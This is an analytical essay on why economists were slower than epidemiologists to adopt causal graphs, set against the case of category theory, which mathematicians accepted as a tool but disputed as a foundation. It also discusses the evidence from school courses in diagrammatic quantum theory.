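*Pearl before economists* (Huntington-Klein, 2022) illustrates the danger of controlling for a common effect with a trial of tutoring whose analysis includes only students who later get into college. In an invented example, suppose a lottery gives half the students tutoring. Half of each group are able students, who score 100, and the rest score 80. Tutoring has no effect on scores, but either tutoring or ability is enough to get a student into college. Among all students, the tutored and the untutored both average 90. Every tutored student goes to college, so the tutored college students also average 90. Among the untutored, only the able students go, and they average 100. In the college sample, tutoring therefore seems to lower scores by 10 points.

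In potential-outcome notation, Y(1) = Y(0) for every student. College attendance also has two potential values, C(1) with tutoring and C(0) without. C(1) is "yes" for everyone, while C(0) is "yes" only for able students. The college sample therefore compares

E[Y(1) | C(1) = yes] − E[Y(0) | C(0) = yes] = 90 − 100 = −10.

The two averages are for different groups of people, so their difference isn't the effect of tutoring on anyone.

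The graph is tutoring → college ← ability → score. College is a collider, so the path from tutoring to score is blocked until the researcher selects on college. The graph shows the bias without any calculation, but not its size.

To avoid this mistake, users of potential outcomes already had a rule against controlling for anything the treatment may have changed. The rule doesn't cover colliders that come before the treatment. In Pearl's example, attitudes to social norms affect both smoking and seat-belt use, and attitudes to safety affect both seat-belt use and lung cancer. Seat-belt use is therefore a collider, and controlling for it biases the estimated effect of smoking on lung cancer, even though the usual advice is to control for everything that precedes the treatment.

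In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), the economist Guido Imbens accepts the logic but doubts the seat-belt example, arguing that attitudes to safety surely affect smoking too. If so, leaving seat-belt use out of the analysis also causes bias, and the researcher has to guess which bias is smaller.

### Monotonicity and the draft lottery

Imbens's 2020 essay in an economics journal is the fullest explanation from an economist of why economists hadn't adopted causal graphs. He discloses his stake in the answer, having written a textbook on potential outcomes with Rubin. He also recommends Pearl's books to anyone doing empirical social science.

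One of his reasons is that some assumptions economists rely on are easy to express in potential outcomes. For example, Joshua Angrist used men's Vietnam draft lottery numbers to estimate the effect of military service on their later earnings. Suppose that a low number raises the share of men who serve from 20% to 35% and lowers average earnings by $300. If the number affects earnings only through service, the extra 15% of men account for the whole drop, so service cost them an average of $300/0.15 = $2,000 each.

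This also requires *monotonicity*, X(low) ≥ X(high), where X is 1 if a man serves and 0 if he doesn't. This means nobody would serve with a high number but not with a low one. If 20% of men served only because of a low number and 5% served only because of a high one, the net change would still be 15%, but the $300 would mix the effects on two groups. The graph has the same arrow from lottery number to service whether or not monotonicity holds.

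Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens’s Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, replied that there is no such thing as a "DAG approach". Researchers who draw these graphs use *structural causal models*, in which an equation gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and unobserved factors. In the tutoring example, the equation might be score = f(tutoring, ability, other factors). Setting tutoring to 1 in this equation gives Y(1), so the model already contains potential outcomes. Pearl writes monotonicity as the same inequality. The graph only summarizes which variables enter each equation.

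Both are right about monotonicity. Wang and colleagues confirm that a causal graph alone can't express it, but a structural model can. The structural model does so in notation economists already use, so Pearl's reply shows that they would lose nothing by switching, but they would still need a reason to switch.

Pearl presents his formalism as a generalisation, but whether it only adds tools depends on the version. Many users of structural models also assume that the unobserved factors behind different variables are independent. Wang and colleagues count the restrictions this adds for a yes-or-no characteristic, treatment and outcome. Describing all the potential outcomes takes 127 numbers. Assuming ignorability leaves 123 of them free, while assuming independent factors leaves 19. The 104 extra restrictions aren't needed to estimate the average effect, and even a randomised trial couldn't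 test most of them. Researchers can use causal graphs without these restrictions, but an economist who is wary of strong assumptions has to know whether a given version includes them.

Imbens also argues that potential outcomes suit economic theory and policy. A demand curve gives the quantity people would buy at each possible price, which is a set of potential outcomes. In a market, price and quantity determine each other, forming a loop that an acyclic graph can't contain. Pearl answered that economists wrote equations between variables long before they spoke of potential outcomes. Imbens and Pearl each cite Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist who wrote in the 1940s, as a forerunner of their own formalism.

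Imbens and Pearl also disagree about causes that nobody can manipulate. Imbens finds "the effect of obesity" unclear unless someone specifies how obesity is changed, such as by diet, exercise or surgery. Pearl thinks requiring this suppresses ordinary scientific questions, such as how much damage an earthquake does. But some researchers who use causal graphs agree with Imbens, so an economist could share his view and still use graphs.

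Imbens's other two theoretical points are that potential outcomes handle effects that differ between people and come with practical methods of estimation. Pearl replied that structural models have allowed for such differences since 1995. He granted that Rubin's early work gave researchers much-needed guidance but blamed its "clumsy and opaque notation" for later mistakes.

### A hundred variables

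Economists mostly use a few standard research designs, such as the lottery design above. Each involves a handful of variables, and economists worked out long ago when each is valid. Imbens agrees that graphs help with complicated systems but says economists rarely trust such systems. The economist Jason Abaluck went further on Twitter and called drawing conclusions from a graph of 100 variables "an insane approach", because nobody could follow the analysis.

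Economists worry about the arrows a graph leaves out. Pearl's 1995 paper had a graph of soil fumigation, eelworms, birds and crop yields. Imbens added an arrow from birds to yields, because birds may eat the seeds, and one from fumigation to birds, because fumigation may affect the birds' other food. He says it's easy to argue for another arrow but hard to convince a seminar that one is absent.

Pearl replied that even the standard designs usually depend on choosing the right control variables, which is difficult without a graph. Two of his collaborators had given an example in 2014 with four measured variables. A researcher wants to estimate the effect of a workplace training programme on pay and uses distance from home in place of the lottery. People who live nearby may spend more hours in the office. If office hours raise pay, the researcher has to control for them. If they don't, but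 a worker's efficiency affects both hours and pay, hours are a collider and controlling for them makes the design invalid. The example is a good answer to the claim that graphs only help with large models, though it is again invented.

Pearl also showed that checking whether one independence follows from a list of others can take exponentially longer as the list grows, while checking it on a graph stays fast. Graphs have this advantage however they are framed, but it matters little to someone with three variables.

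### Solutions in search of problems

Imbens thought the most important obstacle to economists using causal graphs was a lack of convincing applications. Books on potential outcomes work through real studies in detail, while the main books on causal graphs, including Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's popular *The Book of Why* (2018), rely on what Pearl calls toy models. Imbens thought these models sometimes looked like "a set of solutions in search of problems".

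Imbens's main example is Pearl's *front-door* method. Suppose an unobserved gene affects both smoking and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene doesn't affect tar directly, researchers can estimate the effect of smoking on cancer by combining its effect on tar with tar's effect on cancer. The statistician David Freedman objected that the gene might affect tar and that smoking might cause cancer in other ways. Pearl did not dispute this and deferred to cancer specialists. Imbens concluded that good examples are probably scarce if nobody will defend the assumptions in the favourite one.

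He contrasts this with two methods that economists adopted quickly once they saw them applied. The first is *regression discontinuity*. If students who score 50 or more on a test get a scholarship, those who score 49 and 51 are probably alike in other respects, so a jump in later earnings at 50 measures the effect of the scholarship. Psychologists had this method by 1960, but it was almost unknown in economics until several striking applications appeared around 2000. It is now a standard part of economics courses. The second is *synthetic control*, which compares one place with a weighted mix of similar places. Alberto Abadie and his co-authors introduced it with studies of conflict in the Basque Country and tobacco control in California.

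Regression discontinuity is particularly informative because the same method went unused in economics for forty years and then spread when the examples changed. However, economists' standards also changed in those years, and they came to prize designs that resemble experiments. Both methods were also single techniques that economists could add to the ones they already used. A general language for causes is a larger change to adopt, so it might have spread slowly even with excellent examples.

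Pearl granted that there was "much truth" in the point about the shortage of examples, but he attributed it to advocates of potential outcomes, who had repeatedly warned empirical economists that graphs were "ill-defined," "deceptive," and "confusing." Such warnings could well have discouraged economists from producing applications, but they don't explain why computer scientists writing about graphs didn't work with specialists to produce some, as Imbens suggested. Pearl also overstated the neglect when he claimed that no econometrics paper had acknowledged structural causal models as an alternative. Halbert White and Xun Lu, for instance, published a paper on choosing control variables with causal diagrams in a leading economics journal in 2011.

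### Multiplication tables

Pearl and Imbens argued in public in 2014, under a blog post by Pearl titled *Are economists smarter than epidemiologists?* Pearl wrote that he had compared typical problems in the two fields, found them "strikingly similar", and concluded that only culture could explain why economists used graphs less. He dated economists' "arrow-phobic" culture to 1995, when Imbens and Rubin warned that graphs could give researchers false confidence. In the comments, he compared economists who avoided graphs to teachers who refuse to teach multiplication.

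Imbens replied that remarks like these had made him, and perhaps others, reluctant to engage. He wrote that economists would be convinced by "not attacks on their integrity, but persuasive real-world examples". He and Pearl had each invited the other to speak to their students, so the disagreement wasn't due to a lack of contact.

Imbens and Pearl also discussed the draft lottery. Imbens said potential outcomes had helped him look for flaws in the design because they made him consider separately the men who would never serve. Some of these men might have gone to Canada after drawing a low number, so the number could have affected their earnings even though they never served. Pearl answered that Imbens was tracing a causal path in his head, from lottery number to Canada to lower pay, and so was using a graph. Imbens replied that he had been there, and that historically the categories had come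 from potential outcomes. When two formalisms overlap this much, supporters of each can credit the same reasoning to their own.

Pearl's tone can't explain why economists were slow to take up graphs, because by 2014 they had been passing over them for almost twenty years. His tone may be partly a result of that neglect. But Imbens's reply is direct testimony that the framing put off at least one influential reader.

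### A repair for epidemiologists

Greenland and colleagues introduced causal graphs to epidemiologists very differently in 1999. Two of the three authors, Sander Greenland and James Robins, worked in schools of public health. In 1986 they had published a well-known paper in an epidemiology journal on confounding, the bias that arises when something else affects both the treatment and the outcome. They look back on that paper in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*. Robins had also developed his own theory of causal effects, *G-computation*, and the 1999 paper presents causal graphs as equivalent to it but perhaps easier for the general reader to understand.

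The paper also corrects the checklist epidemiologists traditionally used to find confounders. Under the checklist, a variable is a confounder if it causes the disease, is associated with the exposure, and isn't an effect of either. Greenland and colleagues used graphs to show that checking variables one at a time can fail when there are several possible confounders, as when controlling for reactivity opens a path between pollution and sex. Epidemiologists chose control variables constantly, so an error in the checklist mattered to them, and they could fix it without giving up their statistical models.

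In epidemiology, potential outcomes did not compete with causal graphs, and the same people promoted both. In a second paper from 1999, Greenland, Robins and Pearl describe potential outcomes as already common in the field. In economics, by contrast, some of the leading advocates of one formalism had publicly warned against the other.

Epidemiologists accepted causal graphs from a paper that used a hypothetical asthma study, the kind of example that Imbens objected to. The study's variables were invented, but it illustrated a problem that readers already had.

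### How often health researchers draw them

Pearl says graphs became a "second language" for epidemiologists, but a count of published studies suggests this took a long time. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, searched for health studies from 1999 to 2017 that mentioned such graphs in the title, abstract or keywords, or cited DAGitty, a program for drawing and analysing them. They found 234 studies that used graphs, only 62 of which appeared before 2015. The search would have missed studies that mentioned a graph only in the main text, but Tennant and colleagues still considered graphs relatively rare in applied health research.

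Teaching and software may have contributed to the later growth. Shrier and Platt (2008), in *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, thought many researchers still lacked the tools to use graphs properly, and offered a six-step procedure. The software DAGitty followed in 2011.

Many health researchers who use graphs don't use them very carefully, and adoption seems to have outpaced comprehension. Tennant and colleagues could find the graph for only 144 of the 234 studies. Just eight of those graphs came with citations for any of their arrows, and none of the studies reported checking the graph against the data. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from four top journals. In 39 cases, the researchers didn't control for the set of variables their own graph called for. Missing data explained some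 of these cases, but in 23 they controlled for extra variables. By Deng and Du's count, 67 graphs showed confounders and only 3 showed colliders, although helping researchers spot colliders is one of the main purposes of graphs.

Some epidemiologists thought the graphs had become too influential. In *The Tale Wagged by the DAG* (2016), Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith complained that graphs and potential outcomes were being treated as the whole of causal inference. They argued that this narrowed what could count as a cause, and that a graph built on poor biological or social assumptions could lead to harmful mistakes. They wanted researchers to weigh many kinds of evidence instead.

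### Economists' use of graphs since 2020

Huntington-Klein, an economist who teaches with causal graphs, found in 2022 that his field still made little use of them. He thought that graphs technically added nothing for someone who already knew the standard methods, because any theorem provable with structural models is also provable with potential outcomes. In practice, he expected them to help economists choose control variables and find *placebo tests*, which check for effects that should be zero if the assumptions hold. He thought they would add little to studies of supply and demand or to regression discontinuity.

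By then two textbooks on causal inference for economists, one of them his own, used graphs as a main teaching tool. A 2020 study had also applied the front-door method to test whether sharing an Uber ride affects tipping.

Economists' use of graphs may have grown since 2022, and combining graphs with potential outcomes has certainly become easier. Wang and colleagues describe a *single-world intervention graph*, which Richardson and Robins introduced in 2013. Suppose L affects treatment A and outcome Y, and A affects Y. A researcher splits A into the treatment a person would choose, still called A, which keeps the incoming arrows, and the treatment the researcher sets, called a, which keeps the outgoing arrows. The outcome is then relabelled Y(a). The only path left between A and Y(a) is the fork A ← L → Y(a), so controlling for L makes A and Y(a) independent, which is the ignorability assumption.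 In 2025 Wang and colleagues recommended defining the effect in potential outcomes, using a graph to judge the assumptions, and then estimating the effect with ordinary statistical methods. An economist who did this would use graphs while keeping potential outcomes, the incumbent formalism.

### One formalism, two incumbents

Epidemiologists probably took up causal graphs sooner than economists mainly because of the methods each field already had. Epidemiologists had a checklist with a demonstrable error in it, while economists had a set of designs that they trusted and knew how to apply. Huntington-Klein notes that graphs became popular especially in fields without a strong tradition of causal inference. Similarly, the continental calculus met no resistance in Dublin. Both fields received the same mathematics, so the mathematics alone can't explain the difference in uptake. But because their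 existing methods differed, comparing the two fields doesn't isolate the effect of framing either.

The two fields also face different problems, though Pearl considers them much alike. Markets involve feedback, and the people economists study often choose their treatment because they expect to gain from it. Epidemiologists also heard about graphs from respected colleagues whose work the graphs supported, while economists heard about them largely from a computer scientist.

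Framing probably contributed through the problems chosen to demonstrate the graphs. The 1999 paper corrected a procedure that epidemiologists used, while the front-door example solved a problem that few economists had. Imbens's explanation would be better tested if graph users produced several convincing economic studies that weren't possible with the standard designs. If economists still ignored the graphs, a lack of examples would no longer be a good explanation.

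## Why was category theory accepted as a tool but disputed as a foundation?

Category theory is a closer comparison than causal graphs because mathematicians received the same formalism in two ways. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced it in the 1940s as a language for comparing mathematical structures, and within about twenty years many topologists, algebraists and geometers relied on it. In the 1960s William Lawvere proposed it as a foundation for mathematics, and logicians and philosophers still disagree about whether it can be one.

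### Two loaves or one pair

In *General theory of natural equivalences*, Eilenberg and MacLane (1945) wanted to define "natural", a word mathematicians already used loosely to describe some ways of matching two structures but not others.

An order is a number of loaves and a number of cakes, allowing fractions and negative numbers. We can add orders and multiply them by numbers, so they form a two-dimensional *vector space*, V. A price list gives the total cost of any order. Price lists form a second two-dimensional space, the *dual* of V, written V*.

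Because V and V* have the same dimension, one can pair each order with a price list. An obvious rule is to use the quantities as prices, so an order for two loaves and no cakes gives a price of 2 per loaf and free cakes. If the baker counts loaves in pairs, however, the same order is for one pair, and the rule gives a price of 1 per pair, or 0.50 per loaf. The result depends on the choice of units, which mathematicians call a *basis*, and V has no preferred basis.

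The *double dual*, V**, consists of rules that take a price list and return a number, in a way that respects addition and scaling. Every order v supplies such a rule, namely what v costs at those prices:

η(v)(p) = p(v)

This doesn't depend on the choice of units. When V is finite-dimensional, every rule in V** comes from exactly one order, so V matches V** without anyone choosing a basis.

"Without choosing" is still not a definition, since a choice can be hidden in a formula. Eilenberg and Mac Lane required instead that a natural match work for all vector spaces at once and agree with every linear map between them. Let f turn an order into the flour and eggs it needs, and let W be the space of ingredients. One can convert v into ingredients and then match the result with something in W**, or match v first and convert afterwards. The two routes must agree:

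η(f(v)) = f**(η(v))

They do, because both sides take a list of ingredient prices and return the cost of the ingredients in v.

No way of pairing orders with single price lists passes this kind of test. Let m be the pairing, and let f double every order. A price list p for doubled orders becomes the price list 2p for the original ones. Doubling an order v, pairing it with a price list and converting that list back therefore gives 2m(2v) = 4m(v), but a natural pairing would have to give m(v). The two are equal only if m(v) is zero, so m would have to pair every order with a price list on which everything is free.

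To state the condition in general, Eilenberg and Mac Lane had to define its parts. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end can be composed, composition is associative, and each object has an identity arrow that leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Vector spaces and linear maps form a category, as do topological spaces and continuous maps. A *functor* F sends the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, possibly the same one, so that identities go to identities and F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). Taking the double dual is a functor. A *natural transformation* from F to G supplies an arrow from F(X) to G(X) for every object X, such that the two routes from F(X) to G(Y) agree for every arrow from X to Y. The definition of a natural transformation depends on that of a functor, which depends on that of a category.

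### Words from Kant and Carnap

Mac Lane later said that he and Eilenberg had enjoyed borrowing words from philosophers, taking "category" from Aristotle and Kant and "functor" from Rudolf Carnap. Mathematicians already used "natural" informally, and it was probably the only one of the three words that would have helped a topologist in 1945 guess what the theory was about.

Eilenberg and Mac Lane's paper made only a modest comparison with existing mathematics, and a reader could accept all of it and keep set theory. They described the category as an auxiliary notion, needed only for functors and natural transformations. They claimed to generalise Felix Klein's 1872 proposal to study each geometry through its group of reversible transformations, since a category also allows irreversible maps. They knew that a category of all groups is too big to be a set, and they pointed to existing theories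 of larger collections that could handle it.

According to a well-known story, a journal first rejected the paper for having no content. The story seems to rest on recollection, and the dates don't settle whether it is true. Eilenberg and Mac Lane presented the work to the American Mathematical Society in September 1942, and the Society's *Transactions* published the 64-page paper in 1945. Either a rejection or the war could explain part of the delay. The story is at least plausible, because the paper consisted largely of definitions. By Mac Lane's account, Eilenberg himself thought the subject would need no second paper.

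### Shrinking a disc onto its edge

The same suspicion lies behind the phrase "abstract nonsense", which mathematicians usually credit to the topologist Norman Steenrod, an early user of the theory. The phrase refers to arguments like the standard proof that one cannot move the points of a disc continuously onto its edge while leaving every point of the edge where it is.

Topologists have a functor H, called *homology*, that turns spaces into groups and continuous maps into maps between groups. In dimension 1, H turns a circle into the group of integers, ℤ, and a disc into a group containing only 0. Suppose a disc could be moved continuously onto its edge while every point of the edge stayed fixed. Including the circle in the disc as its edge and then moving the disc would leave each point of the circle fixed. Because H is a functor, the corresponding maps ℤ → {0} → ℤ would have to leave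 each integer fixed. But they send every integer to 0, so the movement is impossible.

The step from spaces to groups is "abstract nonsense", in that it uses nothing about discs or circles and would work for any functor. People use the phrase as a joke to mean that part of a proof is routine, or as a complaint that category theory leaves out the hard part. The complaint is true here, because somebody had to construct H and calculate that a circle gives ℤ.

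The complaint lost force as people found problems they could not easily state without functors. By the 1940s topologists had several ways of constructing homology and no general account of when they agreed. Eilenberg and Steenrod treated a homology theory as a family of functors, connected by natural transformations, that satisfies a short list of axioms. They proved that any two such theories agree on every space built from finitely many triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. They announced the axioms in 1945 and published them in full in 1952. The encyclopedia article *Mac Lane, Saunders* counts this work as an almost immediate use of the functor concept.

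Algebraists had a theory of homology for modules (vector spaces whose scalars need not allow division), and geometers had a similar one for sheaves, which attach data to the regions of a space. In 1957 Alexander Grothendieck listed the properties of a category that were used in the proofs of both theories, so he could prove the theorems once for both. In the 1960s he and his collaborators developed *toposes*, a kind of category suited to geometry, partly to attack André Weil's conjectures about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Pierre Deligne proved the last of these conjectures in the early 1970s using the resulting methods. Weil's conjectures were a hard problem that mathematicians already had, the kind of example that Imbens later found lacking in the literature on causal graphs.

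### Bourbaki keeps its structures

Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians, had been writing a unified treatise on mathematics since the 1930s. The treatise started from sets and built everything else as "structures" on them. Category theory looked well suited to the project, and both Eilenberg and Grothendieck belonged to the group for a time. The members discussed categories at length in the 1950s but never rebuilt the treatise on them. Even the volume on homological algebra, published in 1980, does not use them.

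Bourbaki likely had several reasons for not adopting category theory as a foundation. It had already published many volumes, which it would have had to rewrite. Very large categories also needed more set theory than the treatise provided. Some members, including Weil, were unenthusiastic. The group had also spent years on its own definition of a structure, published in 1957, though it later made little use of it.

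Several members of Bourbaki used categories freely to prove theorems in their own research but declined to start the group's textbook series from them. Framing can't explain this difference, because close colleagues had presented the formalism to them in only one way. The work of rewriting the series can explain much of it, so the decision is poor evidence that Bourbaki thought categories unfit to be a foundation.

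### Sets without membership

Lawvere's proposal was more ambitious than anything in the 1945 paper. The incumbent foundation, ZFC, has a single undefined relation, membership (∈), and treats everything as a set, including numbers. The usual encoding takes 0 to be the empty set, 1 to be {0} and 2 to be {0, 1}, so 0 ∈ 2 is true. An older encoding takes 2 to be {1}, so 0 ∈ 2 is false. Arithmetic works equally well with either, and most mathematicians would say that whether 0 ∈ 2 has nothing to do with numbers.

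In 1964 Lawvere published axioms in which the undefined notions are sets, functions and the composition of functions. The axioms guarantee a set, 1, that receives exactly one function from every set. An element of X is a function x: 1 → X, and f(x) is the composite f∘x. Because an element of a set isn't itself a set, the question of whether 0 is a member of 2 has no meaning in this system.

Other constructions also change, including the product of two sets X and Y. ZFC builds it from ordered pairs, usually encoding (a, b) as {{a}, {a, b}}. Lawvere's axioms instead describe it as a set P with functions p: P → X and q: P → Y such that, for any functions f: T → X and g: T → Y, exactly one function h: T → P satisfies p∘h = f and q∘h = g. When T is 1, every choice of an element of X and an element of Y corresponds to exactly one element of P, which is the property needed from a set of pairs.

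*Axiomatic Method and Category Theory* (2012) describes Lawvere's axiomatization of sets as a reversal of the usual order. Normally one starts with sets and then observes that they and their functions form a category. Lawvere started with the axioms for a category and added others to single out the category of sets.

Lawvere's axioms are weaker than ZFC, but with the axiom of replacement added, each system can be translated into the other. The choice between them therefore makes no difference to what an ordinary mathematician can prove, so supporters of Lawvere's axioms have to argue that these are closer to how mathematicians think about sets.

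In 1966 Lawvere also proposed axioms for a category of categories as a foundation for all of mathematics. According to *One Mathematic(s) or Many?* (2023), this work challenged the idea that set theory must be at the core of any foundation. Logicians therefore assessed it as a proposal to replace set theory in that role.

### Which comes first?

The logician Solomon Feferman made the best-known objection in 1977 and restated it twenty years later on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. In *Category or collection; chicken or egg?*, Feferman (1997) argued that when mathematicians explain what a group or a category is, they "implicitly presume as understood the ideas of operation and collection". A category consists of collections of objects and arrows, with an operation that composes arrows. Someone who doesn't yet understand collections and operations can't understand the definition,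 so a theory of those has to come first. Feferman thought this priority was both logical and psychological.

The philosopher Colin McLarty answered about twelve hours later. Feferman had complained that McLarty and another participant had not properly understood the argument. In *Categorical foundations, reply to Feferman*, McLarty (1997) agreed that he had not, and wrote that he understood it better after the new message but still disagreed. The disagreement was therefore more than a misunderstanding, even if misunderstanding had prolonged it.

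*Toposy-turvey*, another message in the exchange, gives the main reply, which is that someone who uses a topos as a foundation begins with axioms about objects and arrows, without first defining a topos as a collection with operations. ZFC likewise gives axioms for membership without first defining "set". This seems a good answer to the logical half of Feferman's objection, but it doesn't address the psychological half, because students who meet the axioms will in practice already have some everyday idea of a collection.

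According to *Categories without structures* (2009), the philosopher John Mayberry argued that any axiomatic theory in the modern style needs a prior notion of collection that its axioms don't supply. If he is right, Lawvere's axioms can't be a genuine foundation, but neither can a list of axioms for membership, such as ZFC. His argument is therefore more an objection to starting from axioms than a case for ZFC. *The Genetic versus the Axiomatic Method* (2012) rejects this requirement, arguing that category theory needs no background theory to guarantee that its axioms are true.

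In 2003, Geoffrey Hellman also asked which mathematical objects exist according to category theory. The axioms for a category imply the existence of almost nothing, since they describe any category there may be. *Neither Categorical nor Set-Theoretic Foundations* (Hellman, 2012) reviews the contrasting replies. McLarty pointed to particular theories, such as Lawvere's axioms for sets, which do imply that things exist. Steve Awodey replied that mathematics describes structures without needing a fixed stock of underlying objects. Two supporters of category theory thus answered the same critic with different claims for it, which can't have helped onlookers work out what they were being asked to accept.

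Some supporters wanted an *unlimited* theory, in which the category of all groups, or of all categories, would be as ordinary an object as any other. This hope did fail on mathematical grounds. Feferman listed requirements for such a theory, including forming the category of all functors between any two categories, and Michael Ernst showed that no consistent theory can meet them. *Unlimited Category Theories for Mathematics are Inconsistent* (2023) explains the result. Neither of Lawvere's two systems is unlimited in this sense, so the result doesn't apply to them. But a reader who had heard only that "category theory" was supposed to replace set theory could easily think the result had refuted both systems.

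### A generalised what?

Around 1970 Lawvere and Myles Tierney found a short list of axioms for toposes. In a topos one can form products, collections of functions and subsets much as with sets, and the category of sets is itself a topos. Introducing toposes as generalised set theory may therefore seem natural.

For example, suppose each object is a "set" with two stages, today and tomorrow, and a function that maps each of today's elements to one of tomorrow's. A subset may gain members overnight but can't lose any. An element x can then belong to a subset A today, join it tomorrow, or never join. If x joins tomorrow, "x is in A" isn't true today, but neither is "x is not in A", because a negation that is true today must still be true tomorrow. The classical rule that every statement is either true or false therefore fails. Ordinary sets are the special case with only one stage.

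McLarty argued in 1990 that the generalisation claim had produced a false history, in which people invented toposes by loosening the axioms for sets. Toposes actually arose from problems in geometry, topology and algebra. Lawvere came to Grothendieck's work through an interest in the foundations of physics, and Tierney through the foundations of topology. McLarty thought that the false history made categorical foundations harder to understand. A reader who thinks of toposes as modified sets will ask why anyone would modify something that works, and will assume that sets come first.

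Supporters of category theory were partly responsible for the comparison. In *Variable quantities and variable structures in topoi* (1976), Lawvere used "variable set" to mean an object of a topos, just as "vector" means an element of a vector space. The name suits the two-stage example, but it can also lead readers to the interpretation that McLarty objected to.

Mathematicians have called toposes both generalised spaces and generalised theories. Each description is accurate for some purposes but compares toposes with a different incumbent. A geometer who hears "generalised space" sees a new tool, while a logician who hears "generalised set theory" sees a rival to set theory. In a lecture on Grothendieck's legacy, Lawvere (2015) asked for "a more responsible use of the undefined term 'generalization'".

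### Ten axioms and no categories

Tom Leinster changed the framing of Lawvere's axioms while leaving the mathematics almost alone. Leinster (2012), in *Rethinking set theory*, which a widely read mathematics journal published in 2014, states them as ten claims about sets and functions:

- Composition of functions is associative and has identities.
- There is a set with exactly one element.
- There is a set with no elements.
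- What a function does to elements determines the function.
- Any two sets have a product.
- The functions from one set to another form a set.
- The elements that a function sends to a given value form a set.
- The subsets of X correspond to the functions from X to {0, 1}.
- The natural numbers form a set.
- Every function that reaches all of its target has a right inverse.

The word "category" doesn't appear in the axioms. Most mathematicians use nearly all of these axioms every week, but many could not recite those of ZFC.

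Leinster also denied that the aim was to replace set theory with category theory, since these axioms are themselves a set theory. He thought they had wrongly gained a reputation for being advanced because most work on them had been done within topos theory. He rejected the charge of circularity because the axioms never define a category, so readers don't need to understand collections of objects and arrows first.

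This removes much of what people had objected to. Feferman's argument starts from the definition of a category, and no such definition appears here. Mayberry's argument still applies, because the ten statements are still axioms. The question of why anyone should switch also remains, given that ZFC already works and few mathematicians consult it. Introductory set theory courses still mostly teach the membership-based approach.

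### Spiders at school

Category theory has also been used in quantum theory without its vocabulary. Bob Coecke and others drew on it to develop a system of diagrams they call *quantum picturalism*. Wires represent quantum systems, and boxes represent what happens to them. In categorical terms, the wires are objects, the boxes are arrows, and plugging one box into another is composition.

The incumbent describes quantum systems with matrices of complex numbers. The diagrams replace many matrices with "spiders", coloured dots with any number of legs. Two connected spiders of the same colour fuse into one. If two spiders of different colours share two legs, those legs drop off. These rules are enough to simplify a small quantum program. A *controlled-NOT* gate flips a second bit if the first is 1, and its diagram is a green spider on the first wire joined to a red spider on the second. When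 two of these gates are in a row, the green spiders fuse, the red spiders fuse, and the resulting pair shares two legs, which drop off. Two plain wires remain, so the gates cancel. Showing this with matrices requires multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, and each additional quantum bit doubles the number of rows and columns.

Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics* that every equation you can derive with matrices for these systems can also be derived with diagrams. The course book gives many concepts friendlier names and translates them into the standard terms at the end.

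In 2023 the developers taught the system online to British school students aged 16 to 18. They received 734 applications and randomly chose 75 eligible students, 54 of whom completed the course. The students had 16 hours of training over eight weeks, then three weeks for a take-home exam adapted from an Oxford postgraduate course. About four in five had started with little or no knowledge of quantum theory.

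*Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues, 2025) reports as its headline result that 82% of students passed and 48% earned a distinction. Those percentages exclude students who failed an easy two-part "canary" question, meant to identify people who had barely read the material. The paper also reports the marks of all 54 students, who averaged 58 out of 100. Of these, 36 (67%) reached the pass mark of 50 and 20 (37%) earned a distinction. The higher figures are reasonable for students who made an effort, but the lower ones are a better guide to what a class of volunteers would achieve.

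Even 67% is impressive for school students on postgraduate questions. But with no comparison group and no test beforehand, the result doesn't show that the students learned better with diagrams than they would have with matrices. *Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021) recalls the earlier, bolder claim behind the trial, that pupils using pictures could outperform their own teachers using matrices, but no teachers took the exam. The main markers were Coecke and Aleks Kissinger, who wrote the system's university textbook, and Coecke gave significantly higher marks than Kissinger. Several questions also asked students to simplify diagrams, the task diagrams are best suited to.

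Dündar-Coecke and colleagues suggest that students may not need traditional ability in science, because exam scores showed no significant relationship with school grades. But the correlation with mathematics grades was 0.27 in a sample of only 37 students, which is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.5.

*Making sense of quantum teleportation* (Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish study, looked more closely at what students understood, using two short lessons with 18 school students and three trainee teachers. In quantum teleportation, a sender and a receiver share a linked pair of particles, and the sender uses one of them in a measurement that lets the receiver recreate an unknown state without anything carrying it there. In the diagram, a box slides along a wire. One student wrote that the object "is transported through the wire", mistaking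 a rule for redrawing diagrams for a description of physical movement. The full measuring cup caused the same kind of mistaken alignment in the experiments on concrete examples. The most accurate understanding was rare among the school students and appeared most clearly among the trainee teachers, who had already taken a quantum mechanics course. The lessons were far shorter than the British course, so the two studies' results are compatible.

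Later courses haven't yet filled the gap. *How pictures can help school students learn quantum physics* (Anwar, 2026) describes a summer school in Lahore for about 50 students, 80% of whom said they had asked or answered questions, but gives no exam scores. About 45 students attended a five-day course in Hertfordshire, but its optional graduate-level exam had not yet taken place when Borsten and Pise wrote *Can a 16-year-old really understand quantum teleportation?* In *Beyond symbolic algebra with quantum picturalism*, Dündar-Coecke, Yeh and colleagues (2026) count ten further studies finished or under way and expect pooled results by 2027. They also call the 2023 trial "controlled", although it had no control group.

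Diagrams and matrices are different notations, so even a perfect trial would compare formalisms as well as framings. The courses do show that people can start using a formalism derived from category theory without hearing the word "functor", much as programmers can chain two lookups without studying the mathematics of monads.

### Two claims about one formalism

Category theory was received differently as a tool and as a foundation mainly because the claims were different. A topologist could judge the 1945 claim, that it was a useful tool, by trying functors on a problem, and had nothing to give up if they failed. The foundational claim is about which ideas come first and which objects exist. Success in topology has little bearing on that, and because the rival systems can interpret each other, neither side can win by proving something the other can't. The audience was also different, because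 most mathematicians rarely use any foundation directly. The people who cared enough to argue were logicians and philosophers, many of whom knew set theory extremely well.

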